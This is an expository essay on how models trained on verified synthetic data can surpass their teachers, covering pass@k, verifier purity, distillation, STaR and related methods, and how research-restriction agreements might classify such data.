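# Verified synthetic data: how a model can surpass its teacher, and whether research restrictions should treat such data differently

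## Imitation data, verified data and why a research restriction might separate them

Synthetic data is training data that a model or a computer program produces, rather than data that people write or record from the world. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, define it as material produced by an automated pipeline, often a language model plus some tools. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use a great deal of it, partly because good human text may be running short. Some models get worse with each round of training on AI-written text, while others end up better than the model that wrote it.

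Suppose a model, the teacher, writes 64 solutions to a competition mathematics problem whose answer is 204. Each solution is a page of reasoning that ends in a number. A developer who wants to train a second model, the student, could put all 64 solutions into the training set. They would then be imitation data, because nothing in the process could have rejected a solution for being wrong. Alternatively, the developer could use a short program to discard every solution whose final number isn't 204. The remaining solutions would be verified data, with the answer key acting as the verifier. Proof checkers, software test suites, simulators and other models can also serve as verifiers. The teacher and student can be two versions of the same model.

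Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, into a single network that takes less compute to run and is easier to deploy.

Filtering solutions against an answer key is also common practice. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) sampled several solutions per problem, removed those whose final answer did not match the key, and trained models further on the rest. In one of their experiments, the teacher, meaning the model that wrote the solutions, was weaker than the student. The student was Gemma2-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. It scored 4% to 6% higher, in relative terms, on MATH, a set of competition problems, when trained on filtered solutions from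 a model a third of its size than when trained on its own. The small model could write three times as many solutions with the same amount of computing, so it solved more of the problems at least once.

How can a student learn something from a teacher that is no better than itself? Li and colleagues answer with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: no computation on a body of data can add information about whatever the data came from. Write X for the truth about a task, Z_t for the model after t rounds of training, and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the model trains only on its own output, then

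I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t),

and knowledge of the task can only stay level or shrink. The verdicts of a verifier, S, come from outside the model, and they loosen the bound to I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t). The added term is what the verdicts reveal beyond what the model already held. A fixed, stronger teacher counts as an outside source as well, which is why plain distillation works for a weak student.

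This is an upper limit, and training may not reach it. It also ignores the work needed to derive a result. A proof checker's verdict follows from rules that a model may already know, so in the strict sense of the theory the verdict might give the model no new information, even though working it out was the hard part.

Verdicts can enter training in two ways. One is to filter which attempts become training examples; repeating the cycle of generating, filtering and training is called expert iteration. The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where each update uses the verdicts to raise the probability of attempts that score above a baseline and lower the probability of those below it. Rejected attempts still affect training under RLVR, whereas a filter discards them. Both methods count as verified data because the verdicts determine what the student learns to do.

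### Counting attempts: pass@k

Suppose the teacher is right in 5% of its attempts at the problem. About three of 64 solutions will be correct, and a student that imitates all 64 perfectly will also be right about 5% of the time. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. In that case, a developer who keeps only the correct solutions has training data far better than the teacher's usual output.

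The standard measure here is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For one problem and independent attempts with success rate p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems with unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@k they generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

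1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all miss.

Putting the average success rate into the first formula overstates how many problems repeated tries will solve, because problems differ in difficulty. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, in the 5% example, a teacher that averages 5% over a whole problem set might solve one problem in twenty every time and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@64 would also be 5%.

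A correct attempt is also of little use to someone who cannot pick it out from the rest. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both how often repeated attempts include a correct one and how well it can be picked out. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults, the share of issues that a DeepSeek model fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and the projects' own tests identified the successful fixes. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each problem, and these included a right answer for 98% of problems. Without an answer key, the two common ways of choosing an answer, a majority vote and a model trained to score answers, were right on at most about 41% of problems.

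### How pure the kept data are

Real verifiers make mistakes, and a false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts. Take a verifier that accepts every correct attempt and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a share p is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The purity of the kept data, meaning the proportion that is in fact correct, is therefore

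p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 5% and f = 10%, the 64 attempts yield on average 3.2 correct solutions and about 6.1 wrong ones that are accepted, so purity is 34%. Lowering f to 1% reduces the accepted wrong solutions to about 0.6 and raises purity to 84%.

| Teacher's success rate p | No filter (f = 100%) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
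| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 83% |

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so sampling more yields more kept data with the same proportion of errors. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be poor for hard ones. At f = 1%, the data are 84% pure where the teacher succeeds once in 20 attempts, but only 33% pure where it succeeds once in 200. Iyengar's more general version allows for a verifier that also rejects some correct attempts. If the verifier accepts a share τ of correct attempts, τp replaces p in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. A harsh verifier can still deliver clean data, though it discards good solutions.

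Bansal and colleagues report that, without any filter, more than 65% of two Gemma models' solutions to MATH problems ended in a wrong answer. After a language model filtered the solutions, about 25% of those remaining did. By the formula, the judge was at most about a fifth as likely to accept a wrong solution as a right one. An answer key is better at checking final answers but doesn't check the reasoning, and they found solutions that reached the right number by a wrong argument. Whether those count as false positives depends on what the student is supposed to learn.

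In a small experiment, a student model trained on verified data surpassed its teacher. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a network on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues (certain characteristic numbers) of 5 × 5 matrices, and its predictions came within 2% of the truth in 67% of cases. The network then produced 12 million predictions, a verifier kept the roughly one in five that were within 1%, and a student trained on those reached 95%. Part of the gain may be due to quantity, since the student had about 2.4 million examples and its teacher had 200,000.

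Training only on correct solutions does not always produce a better student, however. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) compared three training sets of programming solutions from large teacher models. A student trained on all 445,618 solutions scored 54.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Training on the 151,251 that passed their tests gave 47.0, and training on an equal number that failed gave 52.3. The failed solutions came from harder problems, so filtering for correctness also made the training set easier. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where 1,000 unfiltered solutions gave 50.0% and the 421 correct ones gave 43.3%, although that gap is only two problems on a 30-problem contest. In software repair, by contrast, *Co-PatcheR* (2025) found that wrong samples did harm. It suggests that models have already seen plenty of mathematics and take only the style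 of reasoning from the new data, while a small model that has rarely seen a software patch needs correct ones to learn from.

These results do not contradict the formula. They concern how much a student learns from a given teacher, and a student can learn a good deal from capable but mistaken work. They do not show whether the student can then surpass that teacher.

### Three ways to exceed a teacher

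"The student surpassed its teacher" can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

A *single-attempt gain* means that the student is right more often than the teacher when each has one try. In the running example, a student that learned from the correct solutions might go from 5% to 60%. That is a large practical improvement, but the teacher already had a 96% chance of finding a correct solution within 64 attempts, so the student may only be finding more often the kind of solution the teacher could already find.

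A *coverage gain* means that the student solves problems the teacher does not solve even in many attempts. (Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.) A claim of coverage gain has to state the number of attempts, because a teacher with a success rate of 0.1% fails all 64 attempts 94% of the time but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000. Brown and colleagues point out that any model which gives every possible text some probability would solve everything, given unlimited samples. Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage where a verifier checks only the final answer. In their data, Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solves 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, and much of that is probably chance. On a set of competitive programming problems, where whole programs have to pass tests, every model in the Pythia family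 scored zero after 10,000 attempts. When the teacher scores zero, there are no correct solutions for a filter to keep, so a coverage gain must come from what the student carries over from problems the teacher did solve, or from further rounds in which the improved student becomes the teacher.

A *frontier gain* means that the student can do something no existing model or person can. Surpassing the teacher is not enough, because a student can far outperform a weak teacher, on both single and repeated attempts, and still trail other systems.

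### Why a research restriction has to classify data

The question matters for governance because limits on computing power leave developers free to get more out of each operation through better algorithms and better data. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and to monitor those above 10^22. They use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, so a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would fall below the monitoring threshold in about four years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, counting only the computing power needed to reach a level that some earlier model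 had already reached. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also employs the people who drafted the agreement, who favour a halt. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a separate research group, gives a best guess of 10, with a range from 2 to 50, but calls the evidence shoddy. It adds that most of the progress might come from better data, including synthetic data and distillation.

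Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that only very tight caps on computing power would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that governments would need some limits on research to hold AI development back for more than a few months. Restricted research is research that an international agreement would ban or monitor, and compliance inspection means checking that the parties obey. Once data can substitute for computing power, the drafters of such an agreement have to say which work on data is restricted. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that improvements in data may be hard to define and classify, and mentions limits on the amount of AI-generated data as one possible solution. Under such a limit, the 64 unchecked solutions would count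 as 64 items and the three correct ones as three, although the three are the ones that could help a student model surpass its teacher.

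## Imitating a stronger model: what the student gains and where it stops

Distilling a language model starts with a set of prompts. The teacher writes a response to each one, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the pairs, meaning that an already trained model gets further training on them. The student works through each response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at every position gives a probability to each token that could come next. Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss, which is small when the student gave a high probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, define it as

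L = −(1/|y|) Σ_j log p(y_j | x, y_1 … y_{j−1}),

where x is the prompt, y the teacher's response, |y| its length in tokens and p the student's probability.

This formula has no term for correctness. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the total loss on a response (before dividing by its length) equals H(T) + KL(T‖S). H(T), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the teacher's responses are, and training the student doesn't change it. KL(T‖S), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. With unlimited data and capacity, the student would therefore learn to reproduce everything the teacher does, including its mistakes.

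The teacher from the earlier example gives the correct answer, 204, in 5% of its attempts. If we count all wrong answers as one, a student that also gives 204 in 5% of its attempts has an average loss of 0.20 on the final answer, and a student that gives it in 60% has an average loss of 0.90. Training on the teacher's unfiltered solutions would therefore make the better student worse.

### An early test: copying ChatGPT

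In early 2023 many people believed that open models could cheaply catch up with proprietary ones by imitating them. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. OpenAI did not reveal ChatGPT's weights or token probabilities, but users had posted many of its conversations online. The researchers gathered about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, a site for sharing them, along with 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. Nobody checked the answers for correctness, so this was imitation data in the strict sense. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of it.

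In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with fixed answers, covering exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data did not help, but starting from a larger model did. In one example, the student copied the layout and confident tone of ChatGPT's explanation of a machine learning method, but its explanation was completely wrong.

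Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts found in Wikipedia. A student trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark, so a student can gain knowledge from its teacher where the data cover it. The researchers point out that their broad data set was perhaps a thousandth the size of the data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and could hardly transfer everything ChatGPT had learned from the web.

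### Distillation from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had far more success with a larger and narrower data set. Its reasoning model R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, had learned much of its mathematics through RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, without using reinforcement learning on them. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens each and totaled about 4.3 billion, nearly thirty times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Three-quarters of the samples were mathematics or code. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, while GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI, scored 9.3%.

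DeepSeek also asked whether a smaller model could have done as well by learning directly from a verifier. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The table compares this model with the distilled model of the same size and with R1. All figures are percentages correct on one attempt.

| Benchmark | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled | R1 |
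|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation improved the student more than training it directly with reinforcement learning did, on every test. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already produces occasionally. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its training produced ways of reasoning that a model a twentieth of its size could copy but might rarely have produced on its own. The comparison leaves out the cost of first training R1.

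The distilled model still trails R1 in every row. The reasoning samples it was trained on came from an intermediate version of R1, saved after the first stage of reinforcement learning. That appears to be the version that scored 74.0% on AIME. If so, the student scored within two points of the model that generated its data. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

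This was not pure imitation, however, because most of the data count as verified under the definitions used here. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples, DeepSeek generated several responses to each prompt and kept only those judged correct, either by fixed rules or by another model that compared them with a reference answer. The experiment therefore compares benefiting from a verifier directly with benefiting through a larger model that has already trained against one. DeepSeek did not train a student on the unfiltered responses, so it did not measure how much the filter contributed.

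Without further training, the distilled model can raise its AIME score from 72.6% to 83.3% by answering each problem 64 times and submitting its most common answer. This is higher than R1's single-attempt score, though voting also raises R1's score, to 86.7%. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Under some conditions, a student can get the same benefit in a single attempt and beat its teachers without a verifier.

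### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

The clearest demonstration comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess site. The teachers were human players, so the games are not synthetic data, but the argument would be the same if models had played them. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were given neither the board nor the rules, and were trained only to predict the next character in the game record.

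The paper first proves that exact imitation cannot beat the best teacher. A student that fits the games perfectly plays each move as often as the players do on average. Its expected score is then the average of the players' scores, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. (The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any given position.)

Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, changes this. The software usually raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that in some position the players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. At τ = 1 the student plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At τ = 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and at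 τ = 0.25 it does so 98% of the time. Near zero it almost always plays the most common move, as if the players had taken a vote.

This works only if the mistakes differ. If every player who misses the best move makes the same blunder, that blunder has a probability of 60%, and a student sampling at low temperature plays it every time. A single teacher can be enough if its errors are random deviations from the correct answer, and so can several specialists if each plays the right move in some positions and guesses in the rest.

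In the experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity: a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, whereas a 1500 player does not resemble an erratic 2000 player. They also found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. This supports their explanation, but the evidence is only suggestive because it rests on three data sets. All three models also had 50 million parameters, and the results would look much the same if a model of that size could not play above about 1500 without seeing the board.

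Whatever the explanation for the third model, this is a single-attempt gain. A low temperature makes the student choose more reliably among moves it would sometimes have played anyway. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues make the same point and deny that their result is evidence of a model finding solutions that human experts could not. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of improvement skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization.

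A model can even improve by training on its own unchecked output. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, threw out only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench. All six models improved, though the three that reason at length before answering gained only 2 to 5 points.

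This only appears to contradict the argument from the loss. A model trained on a faithful copy of its own output should stay as it is, but the researchers sampled at an altered temperature and ruled out the least likely tokens at each step. The student therefore learned to match a version of the teacher with its unlikely tokens removed. Their explanation is that some places in a program allow only one token, while others allow several approaches. A single temperature cannot suit both, but training can sharpen the model's choices in the first kind of place and leave them varied in the second. Adjusting the original model's temperature never raised its score above 43.5%.

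The share of hard problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved within five attempts rose from 31% to 54%. Five attempts are too few to establish a coverage gain, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe the method as bringing out ability that the models already had. The method also does not seem to work everywhere. *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, another 2026 study of self-distillation on code, found a gain only with a strict filter, while a lenient one did no better than the control.

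### Students that know more than their teachers

The student may also have an advantage over its teacher, such as a larger network. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained an image classifier on photographs labelled by people and used it to label 300 million more. They then trained a larger student on both sets, distorting its images and randomly disabling parts of its network during training. The student became the next teacher, and the cycle repeated. The final model reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, 2 percentage points above the previous record. The researchers did not check the teacher's labels against an outside source, but each student also trained on the original human labels, so the method did not rely on imitation alone.

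With language models, the student's advantage usually comes from pre-training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model's answers to fine-tune a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the gap between itself and a teacher at the level of GPT-2. The usual measure, performance gap recovered, is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and correct labels would take the student to 80%, a student score of 65% is a recovery of 0.25.

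The common explanation is that the strong model already has most of the knowledge it needs and learns mainly what the task is from the weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with tests on hundreds of checkpoints saved during pre-training. The ability to outdo a weak teacher was absent early on and then appeared abruptly. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias, meaning its systematic errors, like the blunder that every chess player makes.

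Too much imitation can undo the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a student trained for too long begins to overfit its teacher's labels, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the advantage. Both fit the argument from the loss that the student is ahead only while it has not fully matched its teacher.

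*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a follow-up from Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a much higher recovery. A model with half a billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days searching for better methods, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. Several of their methods partially checked the weak teacher's labels against the student's knowledge, by giving more weight to a label when the student's own internal representations agreed with it.

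The agents had a verifier when they achieved the 0.97, though. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from the correct labels. The labels never entered the training data, but the score guided the agents' search. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. *Trust Functions* (2026) verifies labels more explicitly, by training a small network to predict which of the weak teacher's labels are right and discarding the rest. It reports gains that compound when each student teaches the next. This counts as verified data because the network can reject a label as wrong, although the network itself can make mistakes.

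### Whether the strongest teacher writes the best data

A study by Bansal and colleagues suggests that imitation isn't all that matters, because the strongest available teacher isn't always the best choice. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model learned more from a smaller Gemma model's filtered solutions than from its own when both sets took the same amount of computation to produce. The effect was larger with two of Google's commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. At August 2024 prices, one solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash. The 35 Flash attempts included a correct answer for 81% of the problems, against 61% for Pro's single attempt, and students trained on the correct Flash solutions scored 11% to 32% higher, in relative terms, than those trained on Pro's.

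The weaker model's advantage comes from quantity. When each of the two Gemma models supplied one solution per problem, the stronger teacher's data produced better students. In a small human check of MATH problems, the weaker model's solutions also reached the right answer by faulty reasoning more often, by 7 percentage points, but this did not make its students' reasoning worse. Kessler and colleagues found that the choice of examples also matters. For a fixed number of examples, students learned more when the teacher wrote new problems modelled on those the student was least sure of.

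All the results so far that favour the cheaper teacher relied on an answer key to remove wrong solutions. When Bansal and colleagues left out this filter, the larger Gemma model became the slightly better teacher. Flash was still a better teacher than Pro, but two of the three students did better with five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones.

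## STaR: a language model trained on its own correct answers

A model can improve by using an answer key, even without a second model as a teacher. In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write solutions, kept those that ended in the right answer and trained the same model on them. Researchers already knew that language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, which the paper calls a rationale. Rationales for training were expensive because people had to write them, but many data sets paired questions with answers alone, so STaR had the model generate the missing rationales.

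The method needs a pre-trained model, a set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples, typically ten. It then runs in a loop:

1. Place the worked examples in front of each question, and have the model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Discard every attempt whose answer does not match the key.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the attempts that remain.
4. Go back to step 1 with the newly trained model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

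Step 3 always restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting, so progress carries over from one round to the next only through a better training set.

The loop is a form of expert iteration, which other researchers introduced in 2017. In their version, a slow search improves on a fast network's choices, and the network then learns to imitate the results. STaR has no search, so the answer key alone makes the training data better than the model's usual output.

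### Retrying failed problems with the answer as a hint

The model makes one attempt at each question per round, always choosing the most probable next token. Questions it gets wrong add nothing to the training set. Once a new model solves no questions that the previous one failed, the training set stays much the same and the loop stalls.

Zelikman and colleagues deal with this through a step they call rationalization. They show the model the right answer to each question it failed and ask for a rationale that leads to that answer. If the new rationale does end in the right answer, they add it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided. In their notation, the ordinary step samples a rationale r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and rationalization samples from p(r | x, y), where y is the answer. Good rationales may be much easier to find in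 the second distribution.

A more obvious remedy is to make several attempts at a higher temperature. In the STaR experiments, models trained this way were worse than those trained with neither remedy, because more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. Ten attempts also took about ten times as long as one.

### Results on arithmetic, common sense and school mathematics

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The first task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. Before training, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums and almost none of the longer ones. One round with rationalization raised its score on two-digit sums to 32%, and after 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of all the sums. A GPT-J model trained on 10,000 sums without the written steps reached 76.3%. Without rationalization, the model generally did badly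 on sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
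|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0 | – |

GPT-3 is about 30 times the size of GPT-J, but GPT-J trained with STaR came within about six questions of it on CommonsenseQA's development set, 1,221 questions kept out of training and used to measure accuracy. This doesn't show that the small model had caught up in general, because GPT-3 had learned to answer without reasoning first, and the STaR figure is the best from any round on those questions. The comparison with GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone is more informative. STaR scored 12.5 points higher, even though it ended up with rationales for only 87% of the training questions and the other model trained on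 the whole answer key.

On GSM8K, the final model still failed nine problems in ten. Rationalization contributed rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems and made little difference. The loop did not work with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic, because it needs a model that already succeeds more often than chance.

### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

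Zelikman and colleagues also showed that their filter approximates a policy gradient, the standard calculation in reinforcement learning for making rewarded behaviour more likely. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer ŷ matches the key y, and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward over all the questions is

J = Σ_i E[1(ŷ_i = y_i)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. To increase J, a developer needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

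∇J = Σ_i E[1(ŷ_i = y_i) · ∇ log p(r_i, ŷ_i | x_i)].

The term ∇ log p(r_i, ŷ_i | x_i) is the change that makes an attempt more probable. Fine-tuning on that attempt makes the same change, apart from a scaling factor, because the fine-tuning loss is minus the log probability. The reward multiplies this change by 1 for a correct attempt and by 0 for a wrong one, so deleting the wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the rest does the same thing as reinforcement learning with this reward.

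The match is exact only for one small update on fresh, randomly sampled attempts, whereas STaR takes many steps on one batch of attempts that are not randomly sampled. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) show that when most attempts earn no reward, fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. This result is looser but covers more cases.

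GRPO, the RLVR algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, keeps the wrong attempts. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. If three of 64 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +4.5 and each wrong one about −0.22. Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction on fresh samples. Because probabilities sum to one, making the correct attempts more likely already makes the others less likely. The two methods can still behave differently in practice when they reuse a limited number of attempts for several updates.

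*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model in several ways on the same problems. The model's average score on three benchmarks was 23.6% before training. Training only on correct attempts raised it to 52.3%, or 56.1% with a correction for reusing old samples. GRPO reached 56.3%, and PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 52.5%. Unlike STaR, the filtering method samples four attempts per problem and continues training from the current model. The model learned faster this way than with GRPO for about the first 100 rounds. Then its attempts became too alike to produce many new solutions, and GRPO overtook the filtering method.

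*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which describes STaR and its successors with one formula, points out that leaving out the wrong attempts also has the advantage of making training stable. An objective that rewards lowering a wrong attempt's log probability has no upper limit, because the log probability can always go lower.

### What an answer key does not check

STaR checks only the final answer against the answer key, so it can accept faulty reasoning. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a man might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the key gives the train station. In one attempt, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and concluded that the answer was therefore the train station. The filter accepts this attempt because its final answer matches the key. *Curing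 Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example from mathematics, in which a solution wrongly finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but still reaches the correct answer because the problem asks only for |x|.

Multiple-choice questions make such accidents common. If GPT-J either reasoned soundly or guessed at random among the five options, its initial accuracy of 36.6% would mean that it reasoned soundly on about 21% of the questions and guessed correctly on another 16%. Only 57% of the rationales kept in the first round would then be sound. Unsound reasoning can also lead to correct answers that are hard to guess. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders found sound reasoning behind only 58 of 117 correct answers to olympiad-type problems. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound argument.

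Rationalization weakens the filter further, because the model is shown the answer as a hint and a rationale with faulty reasoning can pass by ending with it. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the train station error to the hints they included in some of the training examples, which taught the model that the hint was always right.

Later experiments have cast doubt on the idea. Most current versions show a copy of the model the answer or a full solution and train the model to imitate that copy. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, re-examined two such methods and found that the gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) looked at hard problems that a model had failed 12 times and then solved when shown a worked solution. A third of the new answers closely reproduced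 that solution, and fewer than half were complete arguments on their own.

### Repeating the loop, and where the gains level off

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a simpler loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They dropped rationalization, which in early trials had greatly increased the number of solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Instead they sampled 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 programs for each problem in APPS, a programming benchmark, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Sampling at a higher temperature, which had failed with GPT-J, worked here. Stronger models and answers that are harder to guess may explain the difference.

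"EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first reweights the model's outputs by their reward. If correct outputs get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, this means keeping only the correct ones. The second step fits the model to the reweighted outputs. If both steps are computed exactly, each cycle raises or maintains a lower bound on the log probability of a correct answer.

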